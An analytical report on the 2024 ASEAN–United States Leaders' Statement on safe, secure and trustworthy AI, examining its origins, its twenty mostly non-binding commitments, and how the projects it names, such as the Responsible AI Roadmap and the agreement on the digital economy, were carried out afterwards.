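# The ASEAN–United States Leaders' Statement on Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI (2024)

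## Why did ASEAN and the United States issue a statement on AI in 2024?

The ASEAN-U.S. Leaders' Statement on Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence is a four-page political declaration in which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the United States made twenty commitments on AI. They adopted it on 11 October 2024 at their twelfth summit, in Vientiane, Laos. The statement drew on two separate efforts. ASEAN's governments had spent about a year writing voluntary AI guidance for companies in the region, and the Biden administration had been putting its own AI policy terms into one international text after another.

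ASEAN is a group of Southeast Asian states with about 650 million people. In October 2024 it had ten members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. A different member chairs it each year. It works by consensus and has no power like the European Union's to legislate for its members, so most of what it has produced on AI is advice.

The United States has had formal "dialogue relations" with ASEAN since 1977. The ASEAN Secretariat's *Overview ASEAN-United States Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026) dates their Strategic Partnership to November 2015 and their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership to 12 November 2022. The latter is the highest rank ASEAN gives an outside country. Australia, China, India and Japan also held it, and South Korea joined them during the same week of meetings in Vientiane, according to Mothership's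 *Asean engagement with external partners like China, US & Japan shows importance* (2024).

ASEAN and the United States issued a statement in 2024 partly out of habit. Their leaders had been marking each summit with a joint statement on a theme, which was the new partnership in 2022 and the ASEAN Outlook on the Indo-Pacific (ASEAN's own regional strategy) in 2023. The choice of AI as the 2024 theme needs a longer explanation.

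### The summit in Vientiane

Prime Minister Sonexay Siphandone of Laos chaired the meeting, according to ASEAN's chairman's statement (2024). Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the leaders that he was there on President Biden's behalf (*Secretary Antony J. Blinken At the ASEAN Summit with the United States*, 2024). The prime minister of Timor-Leste attended as an observer. His country did not join ASEAN until October 2025, so it was not among the states that adopted the AI statement.

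Myanmar's representation was awkward because ASEAN had barred the leaders of its military junta from summits since October 2021, offering to receive a "non-political" representative instead. The generals long refused to send one, as Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar sends representative to ASEAN meet for first time in two years* explains, but they sent one to Vientiane. The permanent secretary of the foreign ministry led Myanmar's delegation to the ASEAN–US summit, according to the Consulate General of Myanmar in Dubai's *Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs attends the 19th East* (2024). VOA's *Myanmar crisis dominates ASEAN talks as consensus plan languishes* (2024) identifies him as Aung Kyaw Moe and describes this as Myanmar's first representation in three years. Myanmar therefore sent a civil servant and the United States its secretary of state, although the text was a leaders'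 statement. Formally this changes little, since the text opens in the name of the member states, not the individuals present.

The White House fact sheet for the summit, *Delivering on Our Commitments* (2024), and the State Department's transcript of Blinken's remarks are both dated 10 October. ASEAN's documents give 11 October, as does AP's *Blinken tells ASEAN US is worried about China's 'dangerous' actions* (2024), which puts his address on the Friday. The dates probably differ because Vientiane is eleven hours ahead of Washington in October, so a morning session there falls on the previous evening in Washington. The local date, 11 October, is the one to use.

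The rest of the agenda was much harder to agree on. The chairman's statement has long paragraphs on the South China Sea, Myanmar, Ukraine, Gaza and North Korea, and parts of them show disagreement. For example, only "some countries" called on North Korea to comply fully with Security Council resolutions. The paragraph on AI shows no such disagreement, which suggests that AI appealed to both sides partly because they could agree on it.

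The partnership's planning cycle may also have been a reason for the statement, though neither side said so. ASEAN and the United States work under five-year plans of action, and they reported that they had fulfilled 98.37 percent of the current one with more than a year left. They were about to start on a plan for 2026–2030 and needed new material for it.

### The groundwork of February 2024

ASEAN's work on AI predates American interest in it. In February 2023, ministers agreed to develop a regional "AI guide", as Reuters' *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023) revealed that June. The ASEAN digital ministers endorsed the guide when they met in Singapore on 1–2 February 2024. In their joint media statement (ASEAN, 2024), they also welcomed a proposal for a working group on AI governance, which would start with generative AI, the kind that produces text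 and images.

Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who chaired the meeting, called the guide a signal to the world's AI developers and policymakers to keep the region's "needs and expectations in mind" (*Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting*, 2024). Southeast Asians mostly use AI that people outside the region build and write the rules for. Teo argued that common guidelines make it easier for them to accommodate ten countries at once.

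The Americans were among the outsiders at that meeting. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took part, along with Nate Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, and Yohannes Abraham, the US ambassador to ASEAN. The US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Participation in the Fourth ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting* leaves open whether she travelled to Singapore, but it does record that she commended the new guide. The ministers and the United States then endorsed seven areas of digital cooperation for 2024:

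- the existing ASEAN–US digital work plan for 2023–2025
- a model for assessing the cybersecurity of ASEAN members
- artificial intelligence
- training on undersea cables
- principles for moving to cloud computing
- training against online scams
- support for the negotiations on the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, ASEAN's planned common rules for its digital economy

AI was one of seven items. The ministers also endorsed a concrete proposal for it, a concept note for an ASEAN AI roadmap, which became the Responsible AI Roadmap in the Vientiane statement.

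Not everyone who followed the meeting was impressed. BowerGroupAsia, a consultancy with staff in Singapore, contrasted the American showing with China's, which had signed a memorandum on digital cooperation with ASEAN at the same event. In BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024), Heidi Mah called the engagement with the United States "discouraging but not unexpected" and counted no new projects. That is a little too harsh, given the roadmap. But a concept note is a thin thing to set beside a signed memorandum, and if officials in Washington shared her view, they had a motive to bring something more visible to the October summit. (This is inference; no American statement puts it that way.)

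### The documents behind the statement

ASEAN and the United States relied on existing documents to define safe AI instead of writing their own standard. In the second of the statement's twenty commitments (ASEAN, 2024), they promise to strengthen the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI systems "as envisioned in" the ASEAN AI guide, the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025 (the region's general digital plan, which had called for such a guide), the UN AI resolution and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The work is also to be "complementary with national efforts", and the commitment mentions the Biden AI order only as an example of these. That is a sensible way to treat another country's domestic policy, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

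The guide, the resolution, the code and the order address quite different people.

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, ASEAN (2024), is for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" rather than generative AI in commercial and non-military uses, such as a bank that scores loan applicants. It sets out seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. To put these into practice, it recommends that a company give someone internal responsibility for AI, check its data for bias, and tell customers when it uses AI. It also recommends assessing the risk of each system to decide how closely a person must supervise the system's decisions, with a human "in the loop", "over the loop" or "out of the loop".

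The guide is voluntary and does not replace national law. It makes separate recommendations to governments on skills, start-ups, research and public awareness. It draws on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, and cites Singapore's national framework and the OECD's AI principles as earlier examples. Its introduction does not name American policy as a model.

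The UN AI resolution is broader and is addressed mainly to governments. The United States and 54 other countries put forward the draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), on 11 March 2024 as A/78/L.49. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March as resolution 78/265, which is not binding. By then, China and 122 other countries were co-sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The Vientiane text, issued seven months after the adoption, still cites the draft number.

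Singapore was the only ASEAN member among the resolution's original sponsors. Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam joined later, according to the UN General Assembly's sponsor list. Brunei, Cambodia and Laos did not sponsor the resolution but let it pass, as all other members did. Myanmar co-sponsored it through an ambassador in New York who still represented the elected government that the army overthrew in 2021, while the country's delegation in Vientiane answered to a rival authority.

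The resolution's fourth paragraph matters most for developing countries. In it, the Assembly calls on states to help them share in the benefits of AI and to "urgently" mobilise technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", capacity building, technical assistance and financing. The Assembly also tells governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, and encourages testing before deployment, labelling of AI-made content and protection for linguistic diversity in large language models. Neither the resolution nor the ASEAN guide covers military AI.

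The Hiroshima code has the narrowest audience, since it is meant for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published it on 30 October 2023, when Japan chaired the group. Its eleven voluntary actions include looking for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what systems can and cannot do, guarding them against theft and working on ways to mark AI-generated content. No ASEAN state belongs to the G7, and hardly any company in the region built such systems in 2024, so ASEAN was mostly endorsing guidance for American, Chinese and European developers.

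Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the same day. It directed US federal agencies to write guidelines and standards for testing AI, and it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make US developers of the most powerful models report their safety-test results to the government. It also told the State Department to lead work towards an international framework for managing AI's risks and using its benefits. That instruction is the most likely source of any mandate the Vientiane statement has in US policy.

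### Where the phrases came from

The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" is the clearest sign of US influence on the statement. The three adjectives appear in the titles of Biden's order of October 2023, the US-led UN resolution of March 2024 and the Vientiane statement. The statement's sixth commitment also refers to "the safe, secure, and trustworthy development and use of AI", which is nearly identical to the order's title. The G7 used the same adjectives for the aim of the Hiroshima code, so the order is not the only possible source, but the United States contributed to all four texts.

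The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" began in an American order on safety and standards. In the UN resolution, it covers non-military systems that are, among other things, human-centric, reliable, explainable, inclusive, respectful of human rights and privacy, and oriented towards sustainable development. The Vientiane statement does not define the phrase, so the UN's definition is the natural one to read into it. This matters for ASEAN because the UN's definition made development part of the phrase's meaning.

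In June 2024, ASEAN's science ministers wrote of "safe, responsible and ethical use of AI" in the *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024), whereas the American phrase was "safe, secure and trustworthy". The Vientiane text uses the American phrase but also includes "responsible" in several places.

Other wording comes straight from the UN resolution, including the pledge to close AI divides "between and within countries" and the promise to protect people from "all forms of discrimination, bias, misuse, or other harm". The negotiators changed the passage on technology transfer. They kept the UN's phrase "on mutually agreed terms" but made both the transfer and the sharing of knowledge "voluntary", and they dropped the UN's call for financing.

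The parties affirm "digital solidarity" in their twelfth commitment, using a term from US policy. It is the organising idea of the International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy, which the State Department released in May 2024, and it means roughly that countries with shared goals should stand together and help one another build digital capacity. The seventeenth commitment also borrows from the strategy, repeating nearly word for word its first area of action, which is to promote, build and maintain an open, inclusive, secure and resilient digital ecosystem.

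The statement uses so much American phrasing that the United States probably supplied much of the first draft. If so, the references to ASEAN's own guide, working group and roadmap were either a courtesy from the American drafters or additions by ASEAN, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which.

### What each side wanted

American officials presented work on AI as proof that the partnership produced results. The US Department of State's *Secretary Blinken's Travel to the Lao People's Democratic Republic*, published before the trip, listed work on emerging technology, including AI, among the "concrete benefits" that Blinken would highlight. At the meeting, he mentioned AI alongside disease monitoring, power grids and online scams. Two weeks later, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell told ASEAN's ambassadors in Washington that US cooperation with them focused partly on technology,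 according to the Philippine Embassy in Washington D.C.'s *U.S. Officials Discuss ASEAN Summit Outcomes, Regional Issues at Luncheon* (2024).

The White House fact sheet is more specific, listing AI as a "trusted" technology alongside undersea cables, cloud computing and wireless networks. In US diplomacy of those years, "trusted" suppliers usually meant suppliers other than Huawei and similar Chinese companies. Blinken criticised China at the same summit over ships in the South and East China Seas, but neither his remarks nor the fact sheet gives China as a reason for the AI statement. It is reasonable to infer that competition with China was a motive, but these sources do not confirm it.

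ASEAN's aims were more material. The science ministers' statement of June cites a projection that AI could add 10 to 18 percent to the region's GDP, about $1 trillion, by 2030. To achieve this, the ministers wanted training, data centres, computing resources, technology transfer and language models that work in local languages. In his *Intervention of President Ferdinand R. Marcos Jr. for the 12th ASEAN-U.S. Summit*, the Philippine president valued the AI statement's support for interoperability (letting different countries' AI rules work together without being identical) and for finishing the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. VGP's *ASEAN, U.S. adopt Statement on promoting safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh of Vietnam wanted science, technology and innovation to become a new pillar of the whole ASEAN–U.S. relationship.

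ASEAN's members disagreed on how far to regulate AI. In February, BowerGroupAsia contrasted Singapore, which favoured voluntary frameworks, with the Philippines, which had announced that it would propose an ASEAN legal framework for AI when it took the chair in 2026. A joint statement based on interoperability and voluntary cooperation suited both sides because neither had to change its position. Its vagueness also suited the United States, which could offer training and advice without promising money. The statement does not mention the data centres and computing resources on the science ministers' list.

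## What do the twenty commitments require?

The twenty commitments require very little that an outsider could check. In most of them, ASEAN's members and the United States promise to work together on a subject without specifying who will do the work, who will pay for it or when it is due. ASEAN published the commitments as one numbered list without headings, but they fall into four groups by subject: safety and security, compatible rules, training and access, and rights and information. Training and access is the largest group, with eight commitments.

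### Safety and security

In commitment 2, the governments promise to "strengthen the safety, security, and trustworthiness of AI systems", but they do not define those terms. They rely on the ASEAN AI guide and the other existing documents, so an official would have to look there to find out whether a particular system was safe enough.

Commitment 2 contains no test (a procedure that a system must pass before release) or threshold (a level of capability or risk at which extra duties begin). A Thai bank could follow the ASEAN guide when it scores loan applicants, and an American developer could follow the Hiroshima code when it trains a large model. Both would be acting as commitment 2 envisages, though their actions would have almost nothing in common. If either ignored the guidance, no one could use commitment 2 to make it comply. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,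 points out that the ASEAN guide has no enforcement mechanism, even after ASEAN extended it to generative AI in January 2025.

Commitment 2 names only one method, cybersecurity, through "secure ICT ecosystems and enhanced collaboration". The rest of the group has a similar focus. In commitment 14, the governments "affirm the importance of" cybersecurity, data protection and cyber-resilience. In commitment 15, they will "explore initiatives" to teach the public about the security of AI and the risks of misuse. In commitment 17, they will "promote, build, and maintain" a secure and resilient digital ecosystem in which AI can operate. So safety here mostly means protecting systems from attackers and warning people about misuse. None of these commitments specifically addresses models that behave in ways their developers did not intend.

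### Compatible rules

Commitments 4 and 6 are about interoperability. If two countries asked companies to document their AI systems under different laws, interoperable rules might let a company use the same paperwork in both. In commitment 4, the two sides will "collaborate on the development of interoperable AI governance approaches and frameworks", and the United States will support ASEAN in completing its Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which ASEAN's members would negotiate. Commitment 6 extends the aim to international frameworks and technical standards. Neither commitment obliges a government to change a law or accept another country's approval of a product.

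Commitment 5 concerns joint research and development, including "the exploration of AI regulatory sandboxes". A regulatory sandbox is a trial of a technology under a regulator's supervision. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to read X-rays for a limited number of patients over six months. The regulator could relax some rules, watch the results and then decide on permanent rules. The governments promised only to explore the idea, so a workshop on sandboxes would satisfy the wording.

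### Training and access

Commitment 1 sets the priority for the whole partnership, which is "collaboration on AI governance and capacity building" in support of the UN's development goals. It lists five kinds of activity:

- wider development and use of safe AI
- help with national AI strategies and discussions on regulation
- capacity building and workforce training
- digital tools suited to local languages and contexts
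- research and analysis

The list begins with "activities which may include", so the governments could leave out any item on it.

Commitment 3 is the most concrete of the twenty because it names particular pieces of work: the Responsible AI Roadmap, ASEAN's working group on AI governance, a discussion paper on generative AI, and advice on AI for the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. Some of this cooperation had already begun. In the chairman's statement of the same summit, ASEAN (2024) welcomed US support for the roadmap and thanked the United States for helping to develop the discussion paper.

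Four commitments state aims without specifying how to achieve them. The governments will "partner to help close AI divides" (7), "promote inclusivity" so that everyone can enjoy the benefits of AI (8), "empower youth, women, rural populations, and vulnerable communities" to use it (9), and "strengthen and build our collective digital and cyber capacity" (10).

Commitment 19 would be easier to check. The governments will "integrate" AI, the digital economy and cybersecurity into exchange programmes that train officials and small businesses. One could compare a programme's syllabus from before and after October 2024 to see whether AI was added. Commitment 20 depends on companies, which did not adopt the statement. The governments will "highlight the private sector's efforts" to train Southeast Asian workers, and will encourage firms to spread those efforts fairly across countries and populations.

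### Rights, intellectual property and information

Under Commitment 11, the governments will "work together" to promote transparency and respect for intellectual property, including copyright, and to address "foreign information manipulation, including disinformation". They do not take a position on whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission, which is the main copyright dispute over generative AI. They also do not mention domestic disinformation.

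The human rights language is more extensive. In commitment 16, the two sides will "work together to ensure the responsible use of AI", including respect for human rights, privacy and personal data. In commitment 18, they "affirm the importance of" human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle and of protecting people from discrimination and other harm. Commitment 13 adds a "rights-respecting vision" for cyberspace. None of these commitments gives people harmed by an AI system a place to complain. The statement covers the UN resolution's call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law only through the general reference in commitment 2.

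Commitment 12 affirms "digital solidarity", the American term, but defines it mildly as the use of digital technologies "to spread prosperity and solve challenges". A government could accept that definition without siding with the United States on technology.

### Political force, not legal force

The list opens with the firm phrase "We hereby commit to", but many of the verbs that follow are weak. Commitments 12, 14 and 18 require the governments to "affirm" something, which they did by adopting the text. Eight more are commitments to cooperate, collaborate, partner or work together. The statement has no budget, deadline, responsible office or review, so no one is assigned to check whether the work was done.

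A leaders' statement is normally a political document, not a treaty. The National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law keeps a public database of ASEAN documents, which includes both binding instruments, whose ratification the Centre tracks, and "soft law", such as declarations and work plans. The Vientiane statement fits the description of soft law, as it has no signatures and no clause on ratification or entry into force.

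US rules lead to the same answer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), the parties to an international agreement must intend it to be legally binding, and vague undertakings with no objective criteria for performance do not normally qualify. The regulations give the example of a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". The statement's promise to "help close AI divides" is not much more precise. The United States also told the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, that it reserves words such as "shall" and "agree" for binding texts, and the statement uses neither as an operative verb.

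There is some room to argue that the statement is legally binding. "Commit" is firmer than the "should" or "intend to" that the State Department has suggested in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, and the negotiators did not add the disclaimer of legal force that the department says may be useful. US regulations also acknowledge that states can bind themselves in very general language if they mean to. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) describes the International Law Commission's provisional approach, which is to weigh all the elements together when a text does not expressly indicate intent. Here nearly all of them suggest that the statement is political rather than legally binding.

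Aziz and Dehousse (2016) assessed 141 legal instruments among ASEAN members on three measures: obligation (whether the parties are willing to be legally bound), precision (how clear their duties are) and delegation (whether they give powers to a third party, such as a court). By these measures, the Vientiane statement is far from law, since it would score low on obligation and precision and it delegates no powers.

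The statement's non-binding political form also explains why it contains no obligation to pay the costs of cooperation. In American practice, such an obligation requires a binding instrument. The president can join a non-binding instrument without the approval of Congress, and a later president can stop acting on it without formally withdrawing.

The statement can still be useful. Non-binding instruments can carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. Officials can cite them when they ask for staff or propose a project. Within a week of the summit, participants in a US–ASEAN cyber dialogue in Singapore reaffirmed the AI statement, according to the co-chairs' statement from ASEAN (2024). Courts may occasionally consider such instruments too. In the Malaysian outlet Scoop, Peter quotes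 a lawyer named Bon as saying that he and others have used non-binding ASEAN declarations in Malaysian courts. A judge could use the human rights language in commitment 18, but probably not a promise to "explore initiatives".

### What a government could refuse

The wording leaves a lot of freedom, for example on technology transfer. Under commitment 3, cooperation can include "voluntary knowledge sharing and voluntary transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms".

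Suppose a US government laboratory has built an AI model that detects rice disease from photographs, and Cambodia's agriculture ministry asks for a copy. Commitment 3 would allow the United States to refuse without giving a reason, to offer a training course instead, or to ask for a fee and forbid Cambodia to pass the model on. The United States could also withhold the data and methods behind the model, because knowledge sharing is voluntary too. Cambodia could reject the terms or decline to supply crop data in return.

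A breach is harder to imagine. If an ASEAN government required an American company to hand over its source code as a condition of entering the market, the transfer would not be voluntary. A US decision to exclude one member from every activity would be hard to reconcile with the text, which extends the cooperation "to all ASEAN member states". In either case, the injured side could only protest.

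The wording follows a long-standing American position. In a statement on a UN *Draft resolution on "Science, technology and innovation for development"* (2018), the United States dissociated itself from any language promoting technology transfer or knowledge sharing that was not clearly voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. The text agreed in Vientiane includes both conditions. It recognises the subject as one for discussion but gives ASEAN's members no claim on any particular technology.

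### What the statement leaves out

The governments endorsed testing advanced AI models only indirectly, through the documents cited in commitment 2, and did not promise to do any testing. They also did not mention AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries, including the United States and Singapore, had set up to study and test such models. Most ASEAN members had no comparable body to bring to a joint project, which may be why the negotiators avoided the subject, though they gave no reason. Keith's *Governance of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* found a similar imbalance in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group whose only Southeast Asian member was Singapore.

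The statement also omits military AI. This is unsurprising, because ASEAN and the United States discuss defence in separate meetings and the documents the statement draws on are mostly about civilian uses.

The statement's omission of chips matters more for what ASEAN wanted. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the United States controls exports of the most advanced ones. *Codeveloping the Model* (Cory, 2025) describes ASEAN countries as "scrambling" to secure enough computing power for training. Commitment 7 comes closest to mentioning chips, with its reference to "gaps on AI technology". The United States could meet that commitment by offering training courses, even if it refused to license chip exports.

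### Voluntary and vague are different things

The best argument for a broad, voluntary text is that the states adopting it had very different capacities. Trajano (2025), in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, contrasts Singapore, which launched a toolkit for assessing AI systems in 2022, with Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which still had no dedicated national AI strategy or agency in 2025. A binding duty to test AI systems would have had little effect in a country without people to do the testing. A loose text let all ten members take part and adapt the work to their own needs. Keith finds that AI policies in the region are largely compatible, despite key differences, which suggests that governments can make progress on interoperability without a treaty.

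Trajano nonetheless wants ASEAN to move towards binding rules, starting with the countries that are technologically ready. Her concern is that voluntary principles do not protect people from harm that is already happening, such as deepfakes during elections. Cory has a different complaint, which is about delivery. He counts the statement as part of a "normative model" of American engagement and finds it less tangible than China's applied projects. A China–ASEAN AI centre in Nanning had signed more than 65 cooperation projects by his account, 16 of them with ASEAN partners. (A signed project is not necessarily a working one, so the comparison may flatter China.)

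The differences in capacity justify making the statement voluntary, but they don't really justify making it so vague. The governments could have named an office to report on progress, or set a date for a review, without binding Laos to Singapore's standards. The chairman's statement mentions dated ASEAN–US work plans on transport, health and energy, so they knew how to do this. Perhaps the leaders expected officials to fill in the details through the digital work plan, which they noted in the preamble. But that plan covered only 2023 to 2025, so it had little more than a year left.

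## Were the projects named in the statement carried out?

All four projects in commitments 3 and 4 had produced something by December 2026. ASEAN had adopted the Responsible AI Roadmap, set up its Working Group on AI Governance, issued guidance on generative AI and signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which is not yet in force. The statement's contribution is harder to establish because work on all four began before October 2024, as did most of the documented American help.

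### The Responsible AI Roadmap

The roadmap began as a research project, DAI's *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia*. DAI, an American company that runs aid projects, worked on it for 18 months with the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the consultancy Access Partnership and the ASEAN Secretariat. The roadmap's footnotes date the study to 2023, so the work must have started by the middle of 2022, more than two years before the Vientiane summit.

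By 10 October 2024, eight months after ministers endorsed the concept note, the White House was listing among its achievements that the United States had "supported development" of the roadmap. Commitment 3, which promises cooperation on the roadmap, therefore partly described work that USAID had already paid for.

ASEAN adopted the roadmap on 5 March 2025, six weeks into the second Trump administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted*. The text seems to have been written earlier, because it refers to ASEAN's guidelines on generative AI as "upcoming", although ASEAN had issued them in January. The published version (ASEAN, 2025) still opens by thanking the American people for their support through USAID, which the new administration was by then dismantling. The roadmap's stated objectives refer to ASEAN's digital masterplan and the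 Digital Economy Framework Agreement, not to the Vientiane statement.

The plan runs to 2030 and has two levels. It gives ASEAN's own bodies fifteen "cross-cutting" actions, such as training civil servants and building platforms for sharing data. It gives national governments another 23, which depend on how ready each country is for AI:

- "Emerging" countries should write a national AI strategy, name an agency to coordinate it and teach basic digital skills.
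- "Promising" countries should give their AI agency the power to coordinate the rest of government, help businesses adopt AI and open a regulatory sandbox.
- "Advanced" countries should revise their AI rules as the technology changes and learn to use privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing it.

The roadmap is much more specific than the statement. For example, it identifies the countries that should set up a sandbox, while in commitment 5 the governments promised only to explore sandboxes. Its steps for emerging countries also match the gap that Trajano found in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

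After consulting people in the region, the drafters picked eight of the actions as priorities. All eight are cross-cutting, so they depend more on ASEAN's bodies than on any one government. They cover civil servants' skills, start-ups, digital infrastructure, public participation, data sharing, dialogue with companies and civil society, cross-border projects and ASEAN's voice in global forums. The infrastructure priority includes data centres, which the Vientiane text does not mention.

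The plan says openly that earlier AI plans in the region faltered because of poor coordination, agencies with unclear mandates and a preference for projects that attract investors. Because experts had advised that top-down approaches seldom work in ASEAN, it lets governments proceed "at their own pace and in their own manner". That is realistic, but it means a government can ignore its part of the plan without breaking any rule. The plan's 38 actions are also a lot for governments that already struggle to coordinate.

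The roadmap's adoption does not show whether governments are following it. The ASEAN Secretariat's May 2026 overview of relations with the United States does not mention the roadmap, and neither does Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January 2026 meeting. Both documents are short, so these omissions don't prove much, but if the roadmap were driving policy, at least one of them would probably mention it.

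### The working group and the guidance on generative AI

ASEAN set up the working group sometime between February 2024, when its digital ministers welcomed the proposal, and February 2025, when its defence ministers welcomed the group's establishment in the *JS on Cooperation in the Field of AI in the Defence Sector* (2025). Cory names Singapore as the group's chair in November 2025. According to Crowell & Moring, the group is now ASEAN's main point of contact on AI for outsiders.

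The United States has no documented role in running the group. In November 2025, Cory was still urging American officials to "set up regular working-level engagement" with it, which suggests they had none. One initiative planned for 2026, a dialogue with companies on AI, draws on ASEAN's own technology fund. ASEAN also established an AI Safety Network in 2025, with a secretariat planned for Kuala Lumpur, but the Vientiane statement includes no such project.

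The American contribution to the guidance on generative AI is better documented, but only for the early discussion paper. The guidance came out in January 2025 as an extension of the ASEAN AI guide, which OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* also describes. It covers systems that the original guide did not, such as a customer-service chatbot built on a large language model.

The discussion paper probably informed the expanded guide, and some American advice may have too. Crowell & Moring credits the guide to the working group and does not mention American help. ASEAN also issued the guide only three months after the summit, so the statement had little time to influence it.

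### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement is the only one of the four projects that creates legal obligations. ASEAN's members began negotiating it in September 2023. Nearly two years later they announced its "substantial conclusion", as described in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement substantially concludes, key agreements and MOU signed*. After this announcement but before the signing, Marie Sherylyn Aquia, a Philippine trade official, told BusinessWorld that delegates were still negotiating several articles.

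On 7 May 2026, economic ministers meeting in Cebu told their officials to settle the remaining issues in the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. The officials did so in Manila on 27–29 May (ASEAN, 2026). Ministers signed the agreement there on 14 November (Cepeda, 2026), and President Marcos handed the signed text to ASEAN's secretary-general the next day (Nuval, 2026).

The agreement will enter into force on 13 May 2027, 180 days after the signing. Until then, ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce continues to apply. Aquia had said that the Philippines would have to ratify the new agreement, so it may not bind every member from the same day.

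Descriptions of its AI provisions differ. Cepeda includes AI among the subjects of its "common rules", while the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* refers to "co-operation" in AI. The difference matters because a rule might, for example, stop a government from favouring local AI companies, whereas a cooperation clause might only commit governments to share experience.

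Cooperation is the more likely reading. The officials who concluded the talks named AI only as an example of an emerging technology. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, gave examples of possible first projects, none of them AI projects: digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

The agreement could affect AI more through its other provisions. Rahmat Lim & Partners list commitments on cross-border data flows and the protection of source code. A Malaysian hospital group that wanted to train a model on scans from its clinics in Indonesia, for example, would need a lawful way to move the scans, whatever the agreement contains on AI. Gan said that countries that were ready could open data flows in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security, and that others could join later. This is close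 to the interoperability the leaders had in mind in Vientiane.

ASEAN's economic forecast for the agreement deserves some caution. Its officials cite studies in which the region's digital economy reaches $2 trillion by 2030 with the agreement, against $1 trillion on current trends. Even the lower figure looks high. Cepeda cites a report by Google, Temasek and Bain & Company that puts the digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and expects it to pass $1 trillion only by 2035. (The studies may not define the digital economy in the same way.)

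In commitment 4, the United States promised to support ASEAN in completing the agreement. ASEAN has completed it, but ASEAN's governments negotiated it and the United States is not a party. The White House reported in October 2024 that it had provided technical assistance on AI for the agreement, but didn't describe that assistance. Support for the negotiations stayed on the list of ASEAN–US digital priorities in 2025 and 2026, again without details. The American contribution could have been anything from a few workshops to draft wording for the AI provisions.

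### Follow-up before the change of administration

The earliest known activity to cite the statement was the Fifth US–ASEAN Cyber Policy Dialogue, which the United States and Cambodia co-chaired in Singapore on 17 October 2024. Participants reaffirmed the statement and discussed how to advance a "shared, affirmative vision" for cyberspace, digital technologies and the digital economy, according to the summary ASEAN released in November. The summary contains no new AI project. The two sides had held these dialogues since 2019, so they would almost certainly have met without the statement.

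In Bangkok in January 2025, days before President Trump took office, ASEAN's digital ministers and the United States approved their digital work priorities for the year. According to the ASEAN Secretariat, these continued the priorities of 2024. AI was on the list, but it had been there since February 2024, eight months before the summit. The 2025 priorities were an obvious next place to include any new work the leaders had meant their statement to start.

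That month the ministers finished one item from the 2024 list by endorsing a model for assessing the cybersecurity of ASEAN's members, whose development the US-ASEAN Business Council, an association of American companies, had led. In January 2026, under a different president, the United States confirmed six priorities for the year that nearly matched the Biden administration's list: AI, undersea cables, cloud computing, online scams, cybersecurity and support for the Digital Economy Framework Agreement.

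### The money after USAID

USAID's closure put the statement's promises of training and advice at risk, because the agency had paid for the roadmap and launched the main American aid programme for ASEAN as a bloc. President Trump paused foreign aid on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration then cancelled most of USAID's programmes, and the State Department took over the rest on 1 July. The leaders had not promised any funding in Vientiane, so ASEAN could not accuse the United States of breaking such a promise.

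In November 2025, Cory went through the programmes that mattered for digital policy in the region. His account gives this picture:

| Programme or body | Work relevant to AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Better Access and Connectivity, a USAID project in the Philippines | Digital policy, including AI | Cut |
| US–Singapore Third Country Training Program | Courses for Southeast Asian countries since 2012, some on digital policy | Cut |
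| ASEAN-U.S. Partnership Program | Regional policy, cooperation and capacity building | Kept |
| Standards Alliance and the American National Standards Institute | Training and engagement on standards for new technologies such as AI | Kept their State Department grants |
| US International Development Finance Corporation | Finance for digital infrastructure | Kept, with more funding likely |

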